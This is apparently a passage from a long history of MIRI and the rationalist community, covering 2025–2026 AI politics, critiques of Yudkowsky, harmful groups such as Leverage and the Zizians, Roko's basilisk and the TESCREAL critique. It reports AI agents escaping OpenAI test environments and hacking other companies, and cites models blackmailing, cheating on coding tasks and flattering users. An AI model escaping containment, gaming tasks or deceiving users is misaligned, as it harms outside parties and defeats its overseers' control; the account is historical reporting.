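In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example of the treaty it wanted, under which governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and restrict some kinds of research. The team also commented on a Senate bill and took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI. Also in November, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a colleague spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. These invitations are good evidence that officials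 were willing to listen to MIRI, which they rarely did before 2023, but no government took up the treaty.

MIRI's money came mostly from a few donors, as it always had. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and aimed for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In 2015 a record fundraiser had raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015). More than half of the 350 were new, so the campaign had probably reached people outside the old readership, though the new donors gave only 38% of the money. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Those two and the fund supplied 89% of the $16.3 million total. MIRI had spent about $7.1 million in 2025, so it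 could now plan several years ahead.

MIRI used some of its new security to try methods like its old ones. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to MIRI on extinction. LessWrong had worked in a similar way, with rationality as the wider subject. During the spring MIRI's staff published an article in *The Hill* calling on the United States to lead a global halt, spoke at Harvard and Yale, and promoted a documentary that features two of them and sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reported that Soares told an interviewer in October that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%, and that he had not paid into his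 pension for ten years.

A few members of Congress took notice before the events of that summer. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book in Congress in January 2026. According to 4o4 AI's summary of MIRI's March newsletter, Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders. On 30 April Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and called for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

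### The argument over slowing down in 2026

The summer's accidents did much more than any book to make this a national issue. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents began to break out of OpenAI's test environments in May and were hacking other companies by July, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A similar incident happened at Anthropic. On 3 September, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines Humans Cannot* (2026) linked these incidents to a planned bill against superintelligence by Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar.

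In August, METR and Redwood Research, which both have ties to the community, published the first independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It made the attack look much worse than OpenAI's first account had. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had worked at MIRI. The investigation may be the community's most solid contribution to the debate, because politicians could use the findings whatever they thought of Yudkowsky.

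On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism, treats the letter as part of a premeditated campaign. It shows that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the organisers, that one of Guidelight's leaders had long been active in effective altruism, and that Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute gave money to Encode. Some of its other claims are doubtful. For instance, it describes Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders. The ties it documents may explain where the staff and money to circulate the letter came from, but they are weak evidence about why 1,300 people signed it, since many of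 them worked at the companies whose agents had just escaped.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September had the greatest effect on the public. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he accused AI companies of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. His posts drew millions of views, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and he gave AI's ability to improve itself as his reason for leaving.

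Coxon may be the year's most influential person to come out of the rationalist community. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that he spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles. If so, he would have known the argument about self-improving AI long before he joined Anthropic. He might have spoken out even without knowing it, since he had seen the work from the inside.

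Coxon was also speaking to people who were ready to listen. Elmore compared the public's worry to water heating until it boils. Four days after the posts, PauseAI US took volunteers to meet congressional staff, and she found the staff suddenly eager for detail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a longtime LessWrong writer, agreed in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that opinion had already been shifting and that Coxon sharply accelerated the shift.

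Amodei published his call for companies to pace the frontier a few days later. He had spent a decade among people worried about AI risk, so he hardly needed Coxon to introduce him to the subject. He also had a resignation and an accident of his own to answer for, and either would have been reason enough to write the essay. President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and argued that limits would help China, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

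By then, opposition to the AI race extended far beyond Silicon Valley. The Future of Life Institute organised a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, and Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the heads of two large labour organisations among the scheduled speakers. The institute has old ties to the rationalist community through Tallinn and Tegmark, but most of the speakers have none, and union leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI.

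The effect on individual lawmakers is harder to establish. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Casar came to fear extinction directly from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gives no source, though the claim fits what members of Congress had told MIRI about the book's effect on them. He also quotes a magazine report in which Soares describes a meeting with one representative in Washington that about six members joined, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Soares had previously had to fight for their attention. This is Soares's own account, but it is specific, and Elmore's volunteers noticed the same change. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, the witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI and often posts on LessWrong.

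Community writers also answered their critics. Steven Pinker, a speaker at the last Singularity Summit, argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any mind can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that he needed no grand theory of intelligence. He argued that each generation of language models had been plainly more capable than the last, and that one would eventually surpass humans. Like Hanson's 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, this exchange left open how far the trend would continue.

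Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Casar stressed that it would also target systems that improve themselves without human input, and he wanted a verifiable treaty with China. MIRI had asked for something close to this, but so had campaigners from several groups, and nobody has shown that MIRI's drafts shaped the text.

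The spread of the community's vocabulary is easier to trace. Senators at the hearing spoke fluently of misalignment and recursive self-improvement, an idea Yudkowsky had been writing about since 1999. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that humanity could lose control of a machine that improved itself, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported, and members of Congress renewed their calls for a pause. Trump had adopted one of the terms earlier, telling the United Nations on 22 September that his government would now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the term already had a meaning, and he promised to encourage it.

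## Costs to judgement and to people inside the community, 2009–2026

John Baez liked singularitarians because they cared about the future and expected it to be very different from the present. In the introduction to his 2011 interview with Yudkowsky, he also listed them as a tribe, along with environmentalists and people on either side of the argument over global warming. He wrote that members of each tribe easily saw the cognitive defects of the others but missed their own. He thought they were all overconfident because they did most of their thinking among themselves.

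The Singularity Institute was more exposed than most groups to shared errors of judgement, because it hoped to recruit researchers from an audience that one man had taught. Recruits were likely to share any mistake of his that the audience had absorbed. Some of the people the effort attracted were also harmed, mostly in small groups that the institute did not run.

### One teacher and his readers

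A LessWrong reader who had worked as a baker and on road crews, and had only recently begun to teach himself mathematics, asked how an outsider could tell whether the people on the site were the best rationalists around. He found most of its advice on reasoning sound but familiar. Its unusual claims were about decision theory, which he did not have the education to judge, and the danger of AI, which members told him he could judge only after reading the Sequences. He did not see why anyone would start reading them without some other reason to trust the site. The member he was arguing with answered that the point was to learn to think carefully, and that nobody had to believe everything Yudkowsky wrote.

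The community's private vocabulary made the problem worse. Words like "foom" and "Friendly" save time among people who have read the same posts, but a critic who uses them in their ordinary sense seems not to have read those posts. This happened even to Hanson, who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky for two years when they fell out over the word "unfriendly".

Members already knew the main objections to the institute. After Karnofsky advised donors against it in 2012, one commenter wrote that most of his points had long circulated on LessWrong. Another complained that the site kept dissent in its less prominent discussion section, where people noticed it only when a frustrated dissenter broke the rules and was downvoted. The objections did not carry much weight until an outsider whom donors listened to raised them.

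### Whether to discount other people's disagreement

Yudkowsky had thought about whether his confidence was justified. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Suppose two people each give a claim a 50% chance. One sees evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true, and moves to 67%. The other sees separate evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false, and moves to 20%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Odds of 2 to 1 in favour and 4 to 1 against combine to 2 to 1 against, so both should settle on 33%, even without seeing each other's evidence.

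Cowen and Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). Two people who start from the same probabilities can keep disagreeing only if something has gone wrong, and the usual explanation is that each believes he reasons better than the other. Cowen and Hanson thank both Yudkowsky and Wei Dai in the paper, so Hanson, Yudkowsky and Dai all knew the problem well when they argued in 2009 over whether Yudkowsky could discount most people's disagreement with him.

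A few weeks after that argument, Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, defended trusting some unpopular views. He wrote that a correct minority should in theory matter only to the leading scientists in a field, but he thought the world was mad enough for such minorities to be right about very important things. He gave religion, cryonics and diet as examples, and blamed dietary scientists who had ignored their own experiments for millions of deaths. To find the right minority, he proposed starting with disputes whose answers he considered certain, such as the existence of God, and then looking at what else people on the correct side believed. He also imagined Hanson objecting that contrarians were probably only signalling to one another.

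This is a fair answer to Aumann, because a bad reasoner's estimate reveals little about the evidence behind it. But it was a weak check on Yudkowsky, who chose the test questions and had taught many of his readers the answers. In the 2009 survey, longer-standing members were more likely to expect cryonics to work. If a hundred readers accept both cryonics and the danger of AI because the same author persuaded them, their agreement is almost no evidence beyond his opinion.

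Yudkowsky later wrote at length against what he called modest epistemology, which includes a reluctance to trust one's own model of how things work over other people's. His side has had some successes. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan, a member of the community, points out that rationalists were among the first to warn about AI. They also reached correct views of the COVID-19 pandemic while many others were saying that masks did not work. Brennan adds that their clearest successes have been about events in the world rather than human nature.

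Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that the same independence can go wrong when people conclude that mainstream thinking is very bad and decide to work things out for themselves, because some of them are not smart enough to do it well. She also said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". If she is right, a reader could feel independent while taking his opinions from one blog.

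### The charge that no evidence could refute the argument

By 2025 the critics included people who had once been part of the same discussion. Barnett and colleagues found no standard text that everyone worried about AI accepted, but they saw Yudkowsky as a "central figure", so they directed their November essay at the book he wrote with Soares.

The book claims that AI systems end up with alien preferences. Its online appendix lists six kinds of evidence for this, including models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-authors replied that people do all of these things. They thought the list counted against alien motives, because a system that learned from human writing would be expected to pick up human vices.

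They also rejected the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they considered it closer to upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, for example, will very probably think so too.

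Their most important disagreement was over whether developers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. Barnett's side replies in the essay that there is a long period in between. Microsoft would be very hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and AI systems will probably spend some time in a similar position, when people can still correct mistakes. Hanson made much the same case against a sudden takeover in 2008. If AI improves gradually, Barnett's side has the stronger argument, but if one system can improve itself very fast, the period in between may be too short for people to correct mistakes.

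In reply, one EA Forum reader argued that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, just as humans stopped having as many children as possible only once they were clever enough to get what they wanted by other means. Tests on weak systems might therefore miss the problem entirely. Another reader thought the motives need not be alien, because an ordinary selfish person with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous enough. A third linked to the Sequences, where Yudkowsky had already responded to people who accept only one form of evidence. This reply gives some support to the description of him as a central figure.

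Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were hacking other companies. The essay had argued that developers make each version safer by finding and fixing its problems, but in this case the problems affected other companies before OpenAI had fixed them. The agents did not try to kill anyone, though, and the essay had allowed for harms of the kinds already seen in existing systems. Both sides can reasonably cite the summer of 2026 as evidence, which suggests that neither had said beforehand what would change its mind.

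### The bet on mathematics

Barnett and his co-authors do not discuss MIRI's early research, but they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave well. This failure of foresight also makes MIRI's early mathematics look misguided. MIRI spent years on how an AI could trust a successor by proving things about it. Language models learn from text, and nobody writes down their goals in a form that anyone could prove things about.

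MIRI's way of recruiting made this mistake harder to catch. Someone who thought in 2013 that MIRI should study neural networks was unlikely to work through its list of logic courses just to say so. By 2011, SarahC and quartz had both pointed out that the institute had little contact with AI researchers and little credibility among them.

The early choice has a good defence, though. In 2009 most AI researchers had little faith in neural networks either, so their advice might only have led the institute to a different wrong guess. The work also cost little, and Yudkowsky had picked the problem partly because almost nobody else was working on it. Spending a little on a neglected problem can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely. An exact account of what it takes for a machine to keep its goals would also be useful however the machine was built, if anyone could find one.

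This defence is much stronger for 2009 than for 2017. By 2017 deep learning had been succeeding for five years, and MIRI had run three workshops on machine learning. MIRI still put most of its growth into the private project that Soares later wrote off. Outsiders could not read that work, so those who thought it was a mistake could not identify the faulty step.

### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and Benton House

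The costs to people are harder to document. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups in or near the community, most of whom spoke anonymously. Brennan admits to being close to the subject, since the interviewees included former partners and clients. Brennan estimates that perhaps half a dozen groups had very strange beliefs, and thinks some of them did no harm beyond bad opinions.

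Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Members diagrammed how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone forms a firm intention to tell the truth and then says what he really believes. Someone with a passing irritation might conclude that he did not love his partner and end the relationship. When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes passed between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult seriously. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

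Former members of Leverage told Brennan that no single person was to blame. One trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions could not sleep because of her own panic attacks. The researchers lived together and mostly dated one another. Leverage provided their meals, transport and even help with their post, so some were helpless when they left. It rarely dismissed anyone, and its research groups kept their work secret even from one another. Groups with an outside goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed much healthier.

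Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, and picked apart outsiders' choices to show it. When a follower objected to his conduct, he would ask several others about it and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Interviewees described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs, but one thought the cynical teaching had done the most damage, because it had taken them so long to trust people again. Another was still grateful, because he had been stuck in a dead-end job until the leader put him in charge of building the camp, and he found he could run a team of a dozen people.

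Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was also meant to attract talented young people. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He got up to learn programming because "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed". The lightcone here means the whole future of the observable universe. He became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. He believed in the cause as strongly as anyone at Leverage, but the people around him used that belief to help him learn ordinary skills.

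Brennan concludes from these cases that groups go wrong when they spend their time on very long conversations about psychology and one another, and do better when they have a task that can visibly fail. CFAR fits this pattern. It sometimes blurred teaching, management and therapy, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. The causation could also run the other way, because housemates who are quarrelling will naturally spend their evenings talking about the quarrel. Either way, long sessions give a manipulative member more to exploit, so Brennan's advice to avoid them is sensible.

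Many of the people in the troubled groups had little to fall back on. Some were mentally ill or unemployed, or could barely afford a place to sleep in the Bay Area. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were particularly common. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows people from many such groups, said that two members of the same organisation could have opposite experiences, depending largely on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Someone who has moved across the country to live with colleagues loses their home and most of their friends if they resign.

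### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small group of young people, many of them computer scientists, with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Police describe Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known as Ziz, as the group's apparent leader. Investigators connect the group with incidents in which six people have died.

| Incident | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
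| Attack on a landlord, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Two other members were awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Shooting in Pennsylvania, bodies found January 2023 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko, their child, with murder in June 2026 |
| Killing of the same landlord, Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Lind | Prosecutors charged another member |
| Shootout in Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder |

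Responsibility for most of the deaths is still only alleged. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes a separate Maryland case against LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank on trespassing, gun and drug charges. On her way into court, LaSota accused prosecutors of pressing the three to commit perjury by accepting plea deals. In February 2026, seven members of the group were in jail in three states and no jury had heard any of their cases, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The Maryland trial had just been postponed to June after Zajko dismissed a lawyer.

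The murder charge against Zajko came that June. TheBlaze's *'Did not act alone'* (2026) is openly hostile to the group, but it quotes the district attorney, who said that Zajko had accomplices but he did not know who they were. It also reports that Blank had been free on bond since February. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that LaSota would represent herself against a federal gun charge.

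The Vermont case could end in a death sentence, and the two sides disagree about how the shooting began. Prosecutors say Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning, and that agents shot Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) explains that the defence disputes the agents' account of the stop. The agents said they had stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. In July Youngblut's lawyer wrote that the agents already knew the visa was valid, and that more than half an hour into the stop they decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports that the lawyer had by then waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence and received only part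 of it. A hearing on 28 September was the first in over a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

Brennan is confident that the motive was the group's obscure version of decision theory, on which a person should always escalate when threatened. The group had argued for it seriously for years before anyone died. The idea has some logic, because people who can predict that you will fight back whatever the consequences gain nothing by threatening you, so they stop. But suppose you lose one unit by giving in and a hundred by fighting. Always fighting is then better than giving in only if it prevents more than 99 of every 100 threats. That might hold between programs that can read each other's code, the case MIRI's researchers had studied, but a border agent cannot read a driver's policy and can call on colleagues.

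Brennan concedes that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members to ask. The explanation also assumes much of what prosecutors still have to prove. But it fits the fact that the man charged with killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which makes it hard to attribute everything to a leader's control.

Other rationalists had little chance to argue with people who joined the Zizians. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the main sign that someone was becoming a Zizian was that they disappeared from the internet for some months, followed by a news report that the police wanted them for murder. Leverage's members were also separated from other rationalists, though less severely. They went to fewer parties because they had to justify or apologise for their employer there. Brennan advises rationalists to stay in ordinary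 contact with friends in such groups and not to make them defend the group.

### What the recruitment strategy added

One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that rationalists were any more dysfunctional than other people. They might only be "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with an elaborate philosophy behind it attracts far more attention than an ordinary one. The interviewee offered no figures, but the United States has about five killings a year per 100,000 people. If the community had 10,000 members from 2009 to 2025, that rate would have produced about eight murders by members, twice the four that prosecutors attribute to the Zizians.

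The comparison with the national rate is too favourable to the community, because students and programmers kill much less often than the average person. At a tenth of the national rate, the expected number of killings is 0.8 for 10,000 members and 0.16 for 2,000. The result depends on how many people count as members, which nobody has settled. All four killings also involve one small circle, so they are poor evidence about everyone else. No comparison exists for the lesser harms, because nobody has counted abusive houses among, say, young musicians or start-up founders.

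Much of what Brennan describes could happen in any intense young crowd, since many of them have bullies, drugs and high rents. Brennan notes that the Bay Area has a long tradition of groups that become absorbed in their own psychology, most of them with no connection to Yudkowsky. The institute did not run Leverage or Black Lotus. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky kept away from community-building, surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him and discouraged social isolation. He had also argued in the Sequences for what he called ethical injunctions, rules against acts such as murder that hold even when an argument for the act seems convincing. Brennan now wants the community to talk about them more.

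Some costs came more directly from the search for researchers. Brennan thinks the Sequences imply that people can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future, and that this promise draws readers who badly need their problems solved. The promise also selects for temperament. Brennan has argued elsewhere that people become rationalists more because they distrust authority and like knowing what others do not than because they reason especially well.

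The scale of what seemed to be at stake also contributed to the harm. The institute had invited fellows to join in the world's most important task. Such language can push a hesitant mathematician into applying, but it can also make a dispute about housework feel like a matter of life and death, or persuade someone to sacrifice a great deal for a supposed genius. At Black Lotus, some followers devoted their time and money to curing the leader's depression because of what he might achieve afterwards.

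The last cost is the number of people left over, because a strategy that searches a huge audience for a handful of researchers must disappoint nearly everyone who takes it seriously. Yudkowsky expected the rest to give money or help in some other way, and that worked well for Blume. Others had neither money nor research skills, and believed that nothing else was worth doing. Brennan describes them collecting rejections, drifting between small grants, or joining any group that promised to fix whatever kept them from contributing. Many of the long, tense conversations began with these people trying to fix themselves in time to save the world.

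Brennan asks the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop acting as if the lives of people without such a job are pointless. The institute could have started by telling every fellowship applicant it rejected about the decision, since some never heard.

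## How the community affected the public standing of AI risk, 2010–2026

Newspapers covering the Zizian killings in 2025 had to explain what the group believed, so some readers probably first read about the fear of superintelligent AI in a story about murder. The case for AI risk had reached the public through an odd subculture, and many people who worry about AI suspect that for years the public had judged the subculture instead of the argument. A graduate student warned the institute of something similar in 2010, in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. If the suspicion is right, some people who dismiss the danger would give the community as their reason, and the same warning would persuade more people when it came from someone else.

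In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. In the later interview, Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracted people from climate change and war. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether a self-improving program would speed up or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapist either way.

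Still, it can be reasonable to judge a claim partly by who believes it. Suppose a listener gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and thinks an eccentric group is twice as likely to take up a false alarm as a true one. If he learns that the warning comes from such a group, he should lower his estimate to about 5%. A 5% chance of catastrophe would still deserve attention, and he shouldn't lower his estimate again each time he reads another article about the group's eccentricity.

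### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued in a post that the kind of AI Yudkowsky hoped to build might have committed itself to punishing people who knew of the dangers facing humanity and did not give all their spare money to reduce them. The AI would want people to create it as early as possible, and those who foresaw the punishment would give more. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the argument would put the reader at risk.

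The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. It relied on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Roko’s basilisk* explains the main step with two agents who live at different times, Alice and Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice can read the program, the threat can induce her to leave the money before Bob exists. Under standard decision theory, Bob would never carry out the threat, because nothing he does later can change what Alice did. But under timeless decision theory, Bob should choose as though he were also determining what Alice predicts about him, so he might carry it out.

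Most commenters rejected the argument. No human knows a future AI's program in the detail that Alice needs, and an AI that could frighten people without punishing them would have no reason to use resources on punishing them. Alice can also adopt a policy of ignoring threats, so that Bob gains nothing by making them. Yudkowsky has since described such a policy for a simpler case, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to split a sum of money. If he thinks $5 is the other player's fair share and the other player demands $6, he accepts slightly less than five times in six. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would do better to ask for $5.

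Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasoned in this way. He was not trying to raise money. According to a 2015 LessWrong post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a commenter told him that threats of torture would bring a mob to storm the institute's gates. Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

Yudkowsky replied angrily under the post, writing in part, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. He wrote that he did not want the post to give people nightmares, as Roko said the idea had already done to somebody at the institute. He also feared that thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive, though he doubted that anyone knew the necessary detail. He later called his outburst very foolish. He said he had never believed Roko was right, but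 was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that harmed its readers, had promptly put it on the public internet.

The ban spread the story. A few months later an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience, inferred from the ban that LessWrong's members accepted the argument. Members could not discuss the subject on their own site, so RationalWiki was the main source on it for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and David Auerbach wrote a Slate article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Business Insider told its readers that the moral was to help the robots, roughly the opposite of the moral Roko had drawn.

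Auerbach understood that Yudkowsky thought the idea dangerous to spread, whether or not it was true. But he also wrote that at least some members held all the beliefs the threat depended on. According to LessWrong's account, he and others offered no evidence for this except the ban. Gwern, a longtime member, reported that a few people, but only a few, took the basilisk very seriously. Outsiders understandably guessed at the number while the site forbade its members to discuss the basilisk. When members discussed the ban years later, one noted that moderators on Reddit, whose code LessWrong used, delete comments all the time without anybody noticing, but that people do notice when a whole post that many have already read disappears.

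The affair did some damage even among sympathetic readers. One wrote that it had forced him to consider seriously whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. Another regretted that Roko had left the site, because Roko was one of the few members who could write for people outside it. Both were still reading LessWrong at the time. At least one new reader found the blog through the publicity and thanked Roko for it.

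### How the basilisk came to stand for the whole argument

By 2020 Roko's basilisk was a familiar joke. The Freethought Blogs post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) described it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or "tech geeks more broadly", and expressed uncertainty about how seriously anyone had taken it.

The basilisk joke did more harm when writers used it to explain other people's warnings. Document Journal's *The Existential Paranoia Fueling Elon Musk’s Fear of AI* (2018) presents Musk as acting out "the same wager". Musk had told an audience that an AI assigned to get rid of spam email might get rid of humans, because they are the source of all spam. The article makes the same comparison with Bostrom's example of an AI that melts people down to make paper clips. Both stories are much closer to the institute's central argument, since the machine destroys people while pursuing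 the goal its makers gave it, not to blackmail or punish them. Readers had good reason to reject the basilisk, but the article encouraged them to reject the stronger argument as well.

In July 2026, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* again used the basilisk to show "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense", though it granted that some people who fear AI believe in no version of the basilisk. The post repeats Slate's report that several LessWrong users had come close to breakdown, a number Slate attributed to Yudkowsky. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares.

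The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, that people who can't find the flaw in a strange argument may still do well to judge it from the outside, by looking at what believing it does to those who accept it. A 2016 MetaFilter discussion, *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes his advice not to "let the geniuses running your industry talk you into anything". This approach protects people from clever nonsense, but it can just as readily lead them to dismiss a correct warning from strange people.

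### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, which he started in 2013, was widely read in the technology industry. He deleted it in June 2020 because Cade Metz, a reporter for *The New York Times*, intended to print his full name. More than 7,500 people signed a petition against printing it, according to *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, the article Metz published in February 2021.

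Metz portrayed the blog as a place where influential people in technology met ideas that were unwelcome elsewhere. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist who studies social networks, told Metz he worried that the blog let extremist views trickle into the industry. Metz also wrote that two prominent AI laboratories had, in some ways, grown out of the rationalist movement. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) read the article as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but thought the benefit was worth the risk.

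Metz's concern had some basis. Gideon Lewis-Kraus had argued in *The New Yorker* that rationalists had given safe harbour to scientific racism and neoreactionary politics, and took pride in holding orderly debates about them with terrible people. Rationalists generally answered that refuting a vile idea was better than making it forbidden knowledge. But LessWrong had banned discussion of the basilisk for years, so its leaders were willing to exclude an idea they thought harmful enough.

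Replies to Metz's article dealt mostly with fairness. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander objected above all to the way Metz had linked him to Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander said the post in question had agreed with Murray about poverty. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021) argued that Metz had fed a mistaken stereotype of the industry as right-wing. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* adds that the story was originally supposed to be a largely positive one about Alexander's early warnings on COVID-19. Metz's claim about the laboratories was also too strong, at least for DeepMind, whose founders had their own plans before Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel.

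Little of this quarrel concerned AI. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* lists half a dozen separate questions in it, beginning with whether Metz should have named Alexander, and complains that some people had an interest in confusing them. A reader who knew nothing about AI risk would have learned that the people who worried about it had unpleasant arguments about race. The critics of 2010 had feared this kind of harm, but we cannot tell from the article how many readers drew a conclusion about AI.

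### The "TESCREAL" critique

The most ambitious academic attack came from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal.

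Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies overlap, share founders and descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say the movement's prejudices survive in the effort to build general AI, which produces systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to give up trying to build a machine that knows everything and to work on defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols.

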